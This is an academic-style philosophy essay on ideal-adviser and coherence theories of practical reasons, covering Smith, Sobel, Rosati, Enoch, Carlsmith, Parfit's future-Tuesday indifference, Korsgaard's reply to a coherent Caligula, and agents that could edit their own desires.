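Someone who wants to help a sick neighbour, flood victims and a lonely uncle might come to want, for its own sake, that nobody suffer. She might then drop her wish to see a rival humiliated. A review in the online philosophy service BEARS quotes Smith as expecting "wholesale shifts" in what people want as this reasoning continues.

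Smith thought that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires, and that no one could have reasons at all unless they did. If a person's reasons depended on whatever desires she happened to start with, they would be arbitrary, and morality would vary from person to person. The agreement had to include every possible rational being, because agreement among all living people might be luck.

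Smith allowed for differences in taste by treating a liking for beer as part of a person's circumstances, so a rational wine drinker could agree that anyone who prefers beer has a reason to order it. Sobel replies that ideals are harder to accommodate than tastes, using a distinction from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. But he opposes cruelty, and does not want to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Some people treat dressing well as this kind of ideal, without thinking that others are irrational if they don't care about clothes. For Smith's agents to agree completely, purely personal ideals like this would have to disappear.

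Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral arguments tend to produce agreement and have ended disputes that once seemed hopeless. Sobel points out that much of this agreement came from factual mistakes, religious authority, a shared culture, or the weakness of those who might have objected. Smith needs cases where good arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree. Sobel also finds it absurd to claim that people would have no reason to avoid pain if rational agents failed to converge.

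Smith now calls his 1994 defence of convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer and Thomas Scanlon. Each considers the other's arguments carefully and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon thinks that right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to each other. To say which of them reasoned ideally, Smith would have to say whose premises deserved belief. He could not appeal to the moral truth to decide this, because convergence was supposed to establish what the moral truth is.

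### From being an agent to caring about others

Smith later tries to derive some shared desires from agency itself, without any moral premises. Philosophers call this kind of theory constitutivist. *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith 2013) begins with the idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard of success. A good toaster, for example, browns bread without burning it. An agent is something that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants, so a good agent is good at knowing the world and at fulfilling its desires.

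These two abilities can conflict. Suppose Tom wants, for its own sake, to believe that his late father was honest. If he is perfectly good at fulfilling his desires, he will believe it whatever the evidence, but if he is perfectly good at knowing the world, he will believe it only if it is true. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must also want not to interfere with its own ability to know things, and must want this strongly enough to override a desire like Tom's.

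He then extends this desire in three stages. It would be odd for an ideal agent to protect its knowledge today but plan to deceive itself tomorrow, so it must also want to preserve its future ability to know things. The same reasoning applies to its ability to fulfil its desires. Finally, Tom directly controls only his present beliefs and desires, so his future ones are beyond his direct control, much as other people's are. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for Tom to protect his own future abilities but not other people's. Every ideal agent therefore wants to help everyone have these abilities, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

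A follower of Hume could object at the start that an ideal agent has no desires to believe things regardless of the evidence. Smith can reasonably answer that an agent might acquire such a desire and would then need something to keep it in check. But this answer supports only a desire to protect one's own knowledge, which a completely selfish agent could have.

The step from Tom's future self to other people is much weaker. Tom could care about more than control. His future self will probably remember his life and carry on his projects, whereas a stranger will not. A tyrant could look after his own abilities for decades while treating everyone else as a tool.

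In 2024 Smith gave another argument for this step. The tyrant gets what he wants only while he is stronger than everyone else, so his success is fragile. In a community where everyone wants to help and not interfere, each agent's success is more secure. Smith thinks this favours a theory on which an agent without these desires is defective. But each member's security comes mainly from the other members' desires. If the tyrant alone stopped wanting to interfere with people, his rivals would be no less dangerous. It is also unclear why the correct theory of reasons should be the one on which ideal agents are most secure.

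David Enoch has a different objection to constitutivism. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the desires that agency is supposed to require. The shmagent asks why it should want to be an agent instead. Michael Bukoski has attacked several of Smith's premises directly. In *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Lindeman offers what she calls a limited defence of Smith against Bukoski.

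If the argument worked, it would settle less than Smith's original claim would. Nora would learn that she has a reason to help everyone, but not how much more she may do for her son than for others. Smith admits that the content and weight of these reasons are extremely vague, and suggests that people could settle some details by agreeing on social rules. He also now accepts that ideal agents may differ in everything else they want, because each person may choose how to live. The remaining question is whether one person's adviser could at least tell her which life would be best for her.

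### Choosing between two lives

Clara is 24 and has two offers, one to train as a hospice nurse and the other to join a currency trading desk. As a nurse, she will learn to notice small changes in a patient's mood and will lose her taste for competition. As a trader, she will come to love winning and quick decisions, and slow conversations will bore her. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) discusses choices of this kind, such as one between the arts and business, in which each path would make the chooser a different person.

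Clara's adviser can easily tell her about hours, pay and the risk of burning out. But to say which life is better for her, the adviser also needs to know what each would feel like, and the obvious way to find out is to live both. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that living one life first can change how the adviser experiences the other. If she nurses first, her memories of deathbeds may make a day's trading profit less thrilling than it would be for a Clara who had never nursed. Trading first may similarly distort her experience of nursing. One of Sobel's examples is a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses cannot find out what another would have been like as her first.

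The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. She would then have two sets of opinions to reconcile. For example, she might have rated both lives out of 10 after living each one.

| | Nursing | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Clara after a life of nursing | 9 | 4 |
| Clara after a life of trading | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |

Nursing wins by a point. But if the trader uses more of the scale, and expresses the same opinions as 2 for nursing and 10 for trading, trading wins by 14 to 11. To add the ratings, the adviser has to know whether a point means the same to both Claras, and it is hard to see how she could learn that from experience.

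In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains why she thinks no adviser could make the comparison. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream does not change a person's tastes, so she can try both and see which she likes. But fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others normally requires being sympathetic. An adviser who could also fully appreciate a life of insensitivity would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

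Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an adviser impossible, and he seems right. A mind with a far better memory and imagination than ours might understand a life without living it, or keep one experience from colouring another. Norlin also points out that a theory could appeal to what Clara would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, which avoids the problem of an impossible adviser. But this more limited adviser may be unable to rank the two lives, and giving her the abilities to do so may make her much less like Clara.

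Rosati's other objection is that people may not care what their advisers want. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how this makes her friends feel, her adviser must be able to empathise with them, and may then want her to stop. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wish may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate would not be moved by the wishes of a chocolate-obsessed version of herself. Railton's wording helps a little, because his adviser has to consider what to want for the actual woman, with her own character. But the adviser's wishes for her may still come from feelings she does not share.

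A fully informed adviser can motivate an actual person to change her values only if she already cares about being better informed or about what the adviser would think. Most people do care to some extent, which is why they ask friends who have tried a job what it was like.

### Why idealise at all?

In his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?*, Enoch asks what justifies turning to an adviser. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong, and she would have no such reason to change the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to improve a person's desires if they are a guide to what is good for her. But on the theories Enoch criticises, her desires make things good for her, so he sees no reason to improve them.

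Enoch suspects that these theorists idealise only because people's actual desires give implausible answers. They usually start from the idea that a person's good must engage her as she is. He thinks this is a reason to appeal to her actual desires, and that adding an adviser just to get better answers is ad hoc. He allows that the objection does not apply to theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary concept of value.

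Sobel replies that a desire based on a mistake is not fully a desire for the thing itself. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Information gives her a more accurate picture of the real marriage, and it can do this without any prior fact about what she ought to want. Sobel compares this to testing which ice cream a person likes best. She might clean her palate between flavours and try them in different orders, so that toothpaste or the previous flavour does not distort the result. These precautions make sense even though only her own liking makes a flavour her favourite.

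He also denies that only actual desires connect a person with her good. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to what would please the child, even though the child doesn't want it yet.

This is a good answer to Enoch about information, but a weaker one about the other changes that theorists make. Unifying Clara's desires, or requiring them to match everyone else's, would not give her a more accurate picture of nursing or trading. Sobel's reply therefore supports Lewis's modest idealisation better than Smith's. The reply is also somewhat weaker if no adviser can accurately picture both lives, a worry Sobel himself had raised fifteen years earlier.

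### One person, many advisers

Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for her, but he argues that the same person can be idealised in many ways, which may give different answers. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. An adviser who has read the novel is an egoist and regards it as a revelation, while an adviser who hasn't read it is still an altruist and may regard it as a kind of brainwashing.

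Full information may not be enough to identify the real adviser, because two versions of the altruist who had read everything in different orders might end up with different values. Facts may also fail to settle a conflict between things she wants for their own sake. And a being who knew everything would need a mind so large that she might find its wishes incomprehensible. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and cannot explain why. The ordinary Carlsmith could instead fill it with happy puppies, whose appeal he understands.

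The altruist could let her present attitudes decide which kind of reflection to trust, but she might be as torn about that as about everything else, and her present views about reflection could be mistaken too. She could ask which kind her idealised self would choose, but then she has to say which idealised self she means. Requiring the adviser to approve of the process that produced it does not help much. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could well approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

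If two watches disagree, their owner can check them against the position of the sun, but if advisers' wishes make things valuable, there is nothing comparable to check the advisers against. Carlsmith concludes that there need not be any further fact that makes one adviser the real authority. A believer in objective value would say that at least one of the conflicting advisers is mistaken. But she would then be treating advisers as a way of finding out what is valuable, as Enoch's comparison with a watch suggests.

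Carlsmith accepts that different idealisations of a person might still converge, and that even partial agreement would be useful. Hardly any version of him, for example, would want to spend its life eating bricks. He also thinks that a person may reject her adviser even if all her idealisations agree. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out like the villain Voldemort, and philosophers have described a perfectly consistent sadist, the coherent Caligula. Carlsmith answers that what someone would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to choose how to respond to it. The same problem arises for proposals to have a machine extrapolate the wishes of all humanity.

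### What to do when the advisers disagree

Clara can still learn a lot from advisers who disagree. She can start by separating what they know from what they want. If both predict that night trading will ruin her sleep, she can use that prediction whatever she thinks of their values. She can also rule out any option that all her plausible advisers reject. If both think turning down both offers and waiting for certainty would be a disaster, she should probably accept one.

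Clara might trust some advisers more than others because of how they came to their views. Carlsmith often imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because he can understand it. Clara might give more weight to an adviser whose changes of mind she can follow step by step than to one who can only assure her that she would agree in the end.

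A person who defers to whatever a long process of reflection recommends may lose something she already cares about. If she is firmly committed to being compassionate, for example, reflection could lead her to give that up. She has much less to lose if she has no firm commitments. Deferring might seem safest if we ignore what she already cares about, because she gains by following such processes if they all agree, and if they disagree, no answer seems better than another, so she loses nothing.

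When the advisers still disagree after all this, Clara has to choose. Her position is much like Kay's with her beach holiday and painting course, and she can avoid needless losses by not giving up one career halfway for a worse version of the other. She can also decide what kind of person she wants to be. If compassion is an ideal for her in Gibbard's sense, hearing that she would stop missing it after a few years of trading will not reassure her.

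Nora's choice is harder because it affects other children. Suppose one of her advisers favours equality and another favours partiality, but both think she should give at least a tenth of her income to children's hospitals. She can give that much without deciding between them. Above a tenth, the advisers disagree, and she has to decide how much spending on piano lessons she is willing to defend to the parents of a child who needs the money more.

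## Consistent but strange: indifference to future Tuesdays and the coherent Caligula

Nora's two advisers disagree about piano lessons, but both want her to help sick children. Another adviser could be just as consistent and recommend something cruel or pointless. Philosophers often use two imagined characters to test how much consistency rules out. One is a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, and the other is a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

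### Hortense and her Tuesday self

Parfit described the first man in 1984. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs, so he knows that the agony will be real and his own. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. According to *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), Parfit thought the example showed that some final goals are simply irrational.

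At any one moment, the man's preferences can be consistent. On a Monday he could score each possible future by adding up all the pain in it except the pain on Tuesdays. Rankings based on a single score never form a circle like Jay's.

His difficulties become clear when we follow him through a whole week. The philosopher Sharon Street worked through them in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, and Petersen retells her example of a woman called Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel. So if she is any good at getting what she wants, she also has to stop her Tuesday self from backing out.

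Street suggests that Hortense might hire thugs to carry her to the clinic kicking and screaming. But her Tuesday self will know every detail of this or any other plan. Street calls Hortense "a person at war with herself". She could avoid all this by paying for the anaesthetic, and would then behave much like anyone else.

Whether she should pay depends on the prices. If the anaesthetic costs £200 and reliable thugs cost £500, the anaesthetic is the better buy even by the standards she has on Monday. If the thugs cost £50, then by the same standards she should hire them. Being good at choosing effective means may stop Hortense from acting on her strange preference without removing it.

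Someone who understood Hortense could also charge her for changing her mind. Suppose she is due for a mildly painful operation on a Wednesday. That morning she will pay £1 to have an agonising one the following Tuesday instead. On the Tuesday she will pay another £1 to have the mild one the next day. She loses £2 a week and never has the operation. Like Jay, she can escape this particular trap by looking ahead, because on the Wednesday she can foresee that she will cancel the Tuesday operation.

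Hortense is inconsistent over time in the same way as the saver. But Street is more inclined to see two agents in one body than one agent with odd tastes. If there are two, neither need be inconsistent. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), points out that this view raises a moral question about what the earlier Hortense is doing to the later one.

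Hortense could end the conflict with herself if she started caring about future Tuesdays, or if she stopped minding pain when Tuesday arrives. The second change might well be smaller, since on the other six days she already doesn't care what she will feel on Tuesday.

### Indifference that lasts through Tuesday

Street's altered case is close to this second repair. An agent called Indy has the same preferences all week, including on Tuesdays. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he has regular periods of detachment from pain, which happen to fall on Tuesdays. During them he feels pain as a Buddhist monk might who stays calm while hot coals burn him. He is equally untroubled by this pain before and after it occurs. Indy never plots against himself, and Street thinks that once we imagine him in detail, he is not so obviously irrational.

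Chappell accepts that Indy may be sane but doubts that he is really indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell when it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Pain feels different to him on that day, so he may prefer, as most people would, to have pain when it will not make him suffer.

Chappell therefore describes a third man, whose mind works the same way every day and who is indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If this man wrongly believed that a Tuesday was a Wednesday, pain would be as agonising for him as on any other day. Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

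1. On Tuesday he goes through intense suffering, after being brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday he goes through moderate suffering.

The third man chooses the first session. If Indy chooses the second, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the first, he no longer looks reasonable. Chappell concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

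He seems right about Indy. But his verdict on the third man rests on intuition, and he identifies no contradiction in the man's preferences. More information would not change the man's choice. During the session the man will beg for the pain to stop, but only because he thinks it is Wednesday. An ideal adviser like Railton's, who knew the date and shared the man's basic concerns, would tell him to choose the agony.

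### Whether the indifference is arbitrary

One could call the third man inconsistent after all, because he treats two identical pains differently. Whether he is depends on what kind of rule he has broken. Procedural principles of rationality concern how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever they are about. Under substantive principles, some things are worth wanting and others are not. Discussing Parfit's example in 2009, Michael Smith concluded, in a passage Petersen quotes, that there is no clear distinction between theories with only procedural principles and those that also include substantive ones.

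The rule that people should treat like cases alike illustrates the problem. It looks procedural because it names nothing worth wanting, but nobody can apply it without deciding which differences matter, since any two pains differ in some way, if only in their dates. Gustafsson faced the same difficulty with circular preferences, when he had to say which outcomes count as different.

So a critic can call the third man incoherent only by defining coherence to require that dates do not matter. A rule this strong might also condemn less peculiar people. If Nora gave up her belief in equality, she would treat two children with the same needs differently because one is her son. Most people think parenthood is a better reason for a distinction than the day of the week. They are surely right, but this is a view about what matters, not only about how attitudes fit together.

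### From acting for reasons to morality

Christine Korsgaard has tried to get much more out of the idea of consistent agency. In lectures published in 1996, she argued that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to morality. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Someone who does this needs a reason before she can go ahead.
2. Treating a desire as a reason means acting on a principle. A free person cannot simply take her principle from outside, so she has to adopt it as a law for herself.
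3. Many laws are possible. One person might always follow the desire of the moment, another might look after her own interests, and a third might act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to. Which law a person adopts depends on her practical identity, meaning the description under which she values herself, such as mother, nurse or citizen.
4. These identities give her reasons only if it matters that she lives up to them. She needs some such identity because she is human, and human beings cannot act without reasons. If she values anything, she must therefore value her own humanity, which is her capacity to reflect and act for reasons.
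5. She must also value the humanity of other people.

Critics of the picture in the first step say that if desires come from outside reason, it is hard to see how they can bear on what a rational person should do. Pendlebury answers in *The Kantian's Desire* that reason can give weight to desires it did not produce. This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves open which desires a reflective person will endorse.

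Korsgaard saw that consistency alone does not establish the last step. If Nora values her own humanity, consistency may require her to admit that a stranger's humanity gives the stranger reasons, but it does not follow that the stranger's humanity gives Nora reasons too.

To fill this gap, Korsgaard argued that reasons are public in the way that meanings are. She drew on Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could ever understand. It is hard for someone who knows a language to hear its words as mere noise, and Korsgaard thought it is similarly hard not to treat other people's requests as reasons.

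She then imagined a man tormenting a stranger, and the stranger asking how he would like it if someone did that to him. The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think that person had an obligation to stop. Since he would make this demand simply as a person, he has to accept the same demand from the stranger.

### Caligula's answer

In Petersen's summary of Allan Gibbard's 1999 reply to Korsgaard, it seems possible for a Caligula to be thoroughly coherent while trying to maximise the suffering in the world. If so, consistent agency does not lead to morality.

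This Caligula can go along with much of Korsgaard's argument. He steps back from his desire to cause pain, considers it carefully and endorses it. He can even adopt a law that everyone should cause as much suffering as they can. If someone could increase the total by torturing him, he would have to agree that they should. When his victim asks how he would like to be tortured, he can say that he would hate it, and that his hating it would make it worth doing.

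A less consistent tyrant would find the question harder. Suppose he thinks his enemies wrong him when they hurt him, simply because he is a person who does not want to be hurt. By the same principle, he wrongs them when he hurts them. He has to change something to be consistent, but he could give up his complaint and keep his cruelty.

Caligula can also resist the fourth step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports several critics' objection that the condition of a thing's value need not be valuable itself. For example, a patient's illness makes a medicine valuable to her, but she doesn't value the illness. Caligula could accept that nothing would matter to him if he could not reflect, and still value reflection only because it helps him plan the next torture.

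Korsgaard's reply is constitutivist, like Smith's later theory. She thinks an agent has to act on universal principles to remain a single agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies this to a member of the Mafia, who may have a strong sense of who he is but fails as a rational agent because he cannot justify his conduct by universal principles.

This is more convincing about the Mafioso than about Caligula. The Mafioso probably expects other people to leave his family and his money alone, so he relies on rules that he breaks. Caligula's law makes no exceptions, and his aims never conflict. To show that he fails as an agent, a Kantian would need to build respect for other people into the standard for agency. Caligula could then ask, as Enoch's shmagent did, why he should want to be that kind of agent.

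The argument about public reasons may be the better reply, because it doesn't depend on finding a conflict among Caligula's aims. Korsgaard is right that most people find it hard to ignore a cry for help. But Caligula can understand every word his victim says and take it as evidence that the torture is working. Korsgaard considered an egoist who objects that she has only described how susceptible people are to one another. Caligula seems to understand other people without being susceptible to them in this way.

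### A considered duty to kill

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath describe someone who believes he has a duty to kill at random. He differs from Caligula because his strange attitude is a moral judgment, not a desire. He need not enjoy killing or want anyone to suffer. He may be calm and well informed, with nothing to gain from the killings, in which case his judgment meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment.

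The duty passes Marcus's test for consistent rules too. If it required each town to kill one resident a year, chosen by lot, every town could comply in some possible worlds. The duty could also survive reflection, since Freivogel's simulations did not rule out any single view.

One response would be to exclude unjustified judgments before reflection begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium, most defenders of the method reject this. They would already need moral and epistemic standards to decide which judgments to exclude, and those standards might conflict with the theories they would accept after considering everything.

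Thomas Scanlon emphasises the process, because people learn more about their judgments as they look for principles. The killer would have to compare his duty with everything else he believes about people, harm and obligation. If he also thinks that every human life deserves protection, he cannot keep both views as they stand. But he could resolve the conflict by giving up the belief about protection.

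Scanlon also says we need not regard the killer as justified, even if he has searched conscientiously for equilibrium. Scanlon thinks we should find out where the killer's reflection diverged from ours. The killer may have started from different judgments, revised them differently later, or considered different principles. At each point we can ask whether we made the better decision or should now change our minds.

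In this case the killer's views diverge from ours at the start, and most people will be confident that the killer's first judgment was the bad one. But the killer can make the same comparison and decide that the mistake was ours. Scanlon could reasonably answer that nobody can compare two sets of views without relying on some judgments of their own.

Carl Knight blames the killer's starting point, comparing such a person to a creationist who follows scientific procedure. The comparison is helpful, but a critic can show the creationist fossils and explain how old they are, whereas the evidence against a duty to kill consists largely of other moral judgments, which the killer may not share. Knight's comparison therefore works best if there is moral evidence the killer fails to see.

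Yuri Cath suggests that a person who starts from beliefs so unlike ours might not be unreasonable to reach a perverse equilibrium. This is easier to accept if a reasonable person can still be wrong.

### Who has made a mistake?

Coherence excludes combinations of attitudes, and each character can avoid those combinations while keeping the attitude that makes other people object.

| Character | What coherence excludes | What it leaves open |
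|---|---|---|
| Hortense | Making plans on Monday that she will overturn on Tuesday | Not caring about pain on Tuesdays, if this lasts all week |
| Chappell's third man | Preferring to avoid pain that he knows will fall on a Tuesday | Choosing agony on Tuesday over moderate suffering on Wednesday |
| Caligula | Aiming at the most suffering possible and also at anything that would reduce it | Aiming only at the most suffering possible |
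| The random killer | Accepting the duty along with principles that forbid it | Accepting the duty and rejecting those principles |

Whether these characters are still making a mistake depends on what makes judgments about reasons correct.

Realists believe that some facts about what people have reason to do do not depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist like Parfit can say that the third man ignores a reason to avoid agony on Tuesday, and that Caligula and the killer are wrong about what matters. On this view, coherence can help people who start with mostly sound judgments, but it does not protect those who start with bad ones.

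A realist still has to explain how these facts would affect Caligula. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if there are such truths and people know many of them, knowing what they ought to do does not settle what to do. If this is right, Caligula could learn that he ought to stop and still face the question of whether to stop. Smith would reply that it is incoherent to judge something desirable without desiring it, so a Caligula who accepted this fact would have to change his desires to remain coherent. But he might never accept it, and coherence would not require him to.

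Constructivists think that what is valuable depends on the point of view of creatures who already value things. Korsgaard and Street are both constructivists, but they disagree about how much that point of view contains. For Korsgaard, every reflective agent's point of view contains a commitment to humanity, so properly understood it rules out Caligula's aim and the killer's duty. Street thinks valuing itself has no particular moral content. She holds that the content of a person's reasons depends on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points" (quoted in Walden 2018, *Practical Reason Not as Such*).

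By valuing, Street means something richer than wanting. If a friend lent Nora her car two months ago, Nora may feel that this counts as a reason to say yes when the friend asks for help. So a coherent Caligula would need a whole outlook in which other people's pain counted as a reason to cause more, not just an urge to hurt someone. If he had such an outlook, then on Street's view he would have reason to act on it, and the third man would likewise have reason to choose agony on a Tuesday. On this view, what matters is contingent, because different things would have mattered if the starting values had been different.

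Many people will find this too much to accept, but Street's view does not require anyone else to tolerate Caligula. Other people's reasons depend on their own values, which give most people a strong reason to stop him. Hortense is a more awkward case for the theory. Her values favour making the booking on Monday and cancelling it on Tuesday, and it is unclear which day's values determine what she has reason to do.

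Walden looks for a position between Korsgaard's and Street's. He points out that some features of people are neither part of practical reasoning in general nor particular values they hold. For example, a man who has absorbed the norm of queuing never seriously considers pushing in at a museum. Walden compares such norms to the grammar of a language, which shapes what people say without fixing what they talk about. He thinks features like these can help determine which judgments about reasons are correct for the people who have them.

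A Caligula who grew up among other people has probably absorbed some of their norms, which might count against cruelty even if none of his personal aims did. But norms can also favour violence, as in another of Walden's examples, where a man from an honour culture responds to an insult by challenging someone to a duel. If Caligula had grown up in a court that admired cruelty, his norms might encourage it.

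Expressivists, including Gibbard, think that when people call an action right or rational, they express their acceptance of norms for how to live, rather than describe a fact of the realist's kind or report what the agent's own values imply. Gibbard can therefore grant that Caligula is coherent and still say that Caligula has every reason to stop being cruel. Gibbard's own ideal is not to be cruel even if he came to want to be, so it covers the case in which he has Caligula's desires.

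This allows an expressivist to condemn Caligula without finding a flaw in his logic. It also lets the third man's friends call his choice foolish, since they can reject his indifference even for the case where they came to share it. But Caligula can express the opposite norms just as consistently, and expressivism provides no neutral test of whose norms are better. Gibbard has to rely on his own norms when he judges Caligula, much as Scanlon relies on his own judgments about the killer.

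Real tyrants usually have mixed motives. A tyrant who wants his subjects both to suffer and to love him may sometimes let a prisoner go. He could become consistent by giving up either desire. His subjects would be safer if he gave up his cruelty, but if he gave up his wish for their love, he would have no reason to release anyone.

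## Agents that can rewrite their own desires

People can rarely drop a desire just by deciding to, so the tyrant will probably go on wanting his subjects both to suffer and to love him. An agent that could delete either desire could end the conflict quickly, but it would have only its existing desires to help it choose which one to delete.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, described an extreme version of this problem in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined that eugenics and applied psychology would one day let a small group, the Conditioners, decide what all later generations would want. Teachers had always tried to shape their pupils, but they passed on a morality they thought applied to teachers as well. The Conditioners would know how to produce a conscience and would have to decide what kind to produce.

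Lewis thought the Conditioners would have nothing to base the decision on. A sense of duty could not guide them, because they would be deciding whether people should go on having one: "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Concern for the survival of the species could not guide them either, because they would be deciding whether people should care about that too. They would still have impulses that nobody had tried to justify, such as a wish for pleasure, so humanity's future would depend on what shaped those impulses, including the Conditioners' heredity, their digestion and the weather.

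### An agent that judges itself

Carlsmith thinks that Lewis gives up too early. Suppose someone could make herself love rocks and cruelty instead of joy and beauty. She can refuse because she would then create a world of rocks and cruelty, which she does not want. Lewis would say that she is using her love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith answers that, if there is no objective morality, people have always had to judge with the values they have, and learning how to alter those values does not take them away. He also points out that Lewis's frightening picture of life without objective morality is not evidence that objective morality exists.

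This is a good reply when everything the agent cares about counts against the change, but it is less helpful when those concerns conflict. Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, describes a man who likes eating chocolate and wishes he did not want to. He could delete the liking or the wish, and either choice would rely on motives he could also delete. Jordan suggests that he look at his whole self before deciding, including why he likes chocolate, what part it has played in his life, and how the liking affects him and others. That should work for chocolate, because the man's other desires, such as staying healthy, will probably favour one side. But an agent whose two deepest desires conflict might understand both perfectly and still find its other desires evenly split.

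There may also be no settled answer for the agent to find. Carlsmith compares people to clay that is still partly soft. A parent who wonders whether to teach a small child to share cannot decide by asking what the child values at heart, because the child does not yet have fixed values. Carlsmith thinks adults are still partly like this, so they sometimes have to choose their values rather than discover them.

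### Three ways to end a conflict

Helen has inherited a valley of 13 fields. She wants the whole valley to be wild, and she also wants all of it to be an orchard, each for its own sake. No valley can be entirely both, so her aims are inconsistent.

The agent might find a reason against one of her desires. Perhaps she wants the orchard because she believes her grandmother planted one there, and then learns that her grandmother kept sheep instead. If the desire fades, she has corrected a mistake and has no reason to miss the desire. But it is also possible that none of her desires rests on a mistake.

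She could also identify with some of her desires and disown others. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, argues that having a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to satisfy it. It gives him "a problem", because he must decide whether to identify with the desire or disown it. Frankfurt imagines a loving father who suddenly finds that he wants to kill his son. He denies that the father has even a weak reason to do it, because the father does not accept the desire as his own. If a disowned desire is irresistible, it moves the person like a tyrant, without any authority.

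Disowning a desire goes further than ranking it second. If Helen ranked the orchard second, she would still plant apple trees on any land that was useless to wildlife. If she disowned her wish for an orchard, she would not count it as a reason to plant trees even on that land. She might go on feeling the wish for years, but the conflict would now be between Helen and a desire she had rejected.

Frankfurt thinks practical reason gets its authority from what people love, and that love is a matter of the will. He can therefore answer Lewis that people do not need a standard outside their own wills. But his view also means that Helen's desires do not settle which side she should take.

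Taking sides may not produce consistency either. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone who considers her desires one at a time could accept several that conflict. If she instead compares them in pairs and gets rid of the less preferred one each time, the result can depend on where she starts. For example, Jay prefers job A to B, B to C and C to A. If he compares A with B first, he gets rid of his desire for B and ends up wanting C. If he starts with B and C, he ends up wanting A, and if he starts with C and A, he ends up wanting B.

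Finally, Helen could change her own desires directly. Suppose a drug would remove her wish for an orchard overnight and leave the rest of her mind unchanged. She would not need a reason against the orchard or the willpower to resist it.

### The Rat Man

Frankfurt uses the term "wholeheartedness" for the state of someone who has fully taken sides among their own desires. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt asked in his early articles which desires belong to a person, as a condition of judging him morally, but in later ones treats wholeheartedness as an ideal of mental health. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, doubts that wholeheartedness is healthy.

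Velleman's main example is a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who both loved and violently hated his father. The Rat Man often had thoughts of harm coming to his father, but he insisted that they were not wishes, and he turned his hostility on himself and on Freud. He repeatedly did things and then undid them. Freud blamed the illness on the Rat Man's refusal to recognise the hatred as his own. Velleman remarks that this refusal looks very much like what Frankfurt recommends.

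Frankfurt could answer that the Rat Man hid his hatred from himself, whereas a wholehearted person consciously rejects the desire. Velleman accepts this difference but doubts that conscious rejection would have been much healthier. He thinks the Rat Man should have admitted his ambivalence and let his anger mix with his love, as people ordinarily do when angry with someone close to them. He suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to people because they are afraid of their own feelings.

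A single case history by Freud is weak evidence about what makes people ill, though Velleman says his point rests on common sense and does not need Freud's theories. Velleman seems right about the Rat Man, and Frankfurt seems right about the father with the pistol. The difference may be that the father's murderous desire has nothing to do with his son, while anger at a parent is usually about something the parent did. The father loses nothing by disowning his desire, but someone who disowns his anger at a parent may never deal with what made him angry.

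Others have defended ambivalence more strongly. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that an important kind of forgiveness involves ambivalence that is hard to reconcile with wholeheartedness. Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, holds that being true to oneself sometimes requires staying ambivalent. If they are right, some conflicts between desires are worth keeping, even for an agent that could end them painlessly.

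### When editing resolves a conflict

A drug that completely removed the Rat Man's hatred would have spared him his symptoms, because the hatred would no longer exist to cause them. Velleman's warning about suppressed feelings therefore does not apply to perfect editing. But the Rat Man would also have lost the chance to learn from his hatred. Frankfurt himself says that a disowned thought can be a symptom, as a twitching limb can be a sign of a hidden illness.

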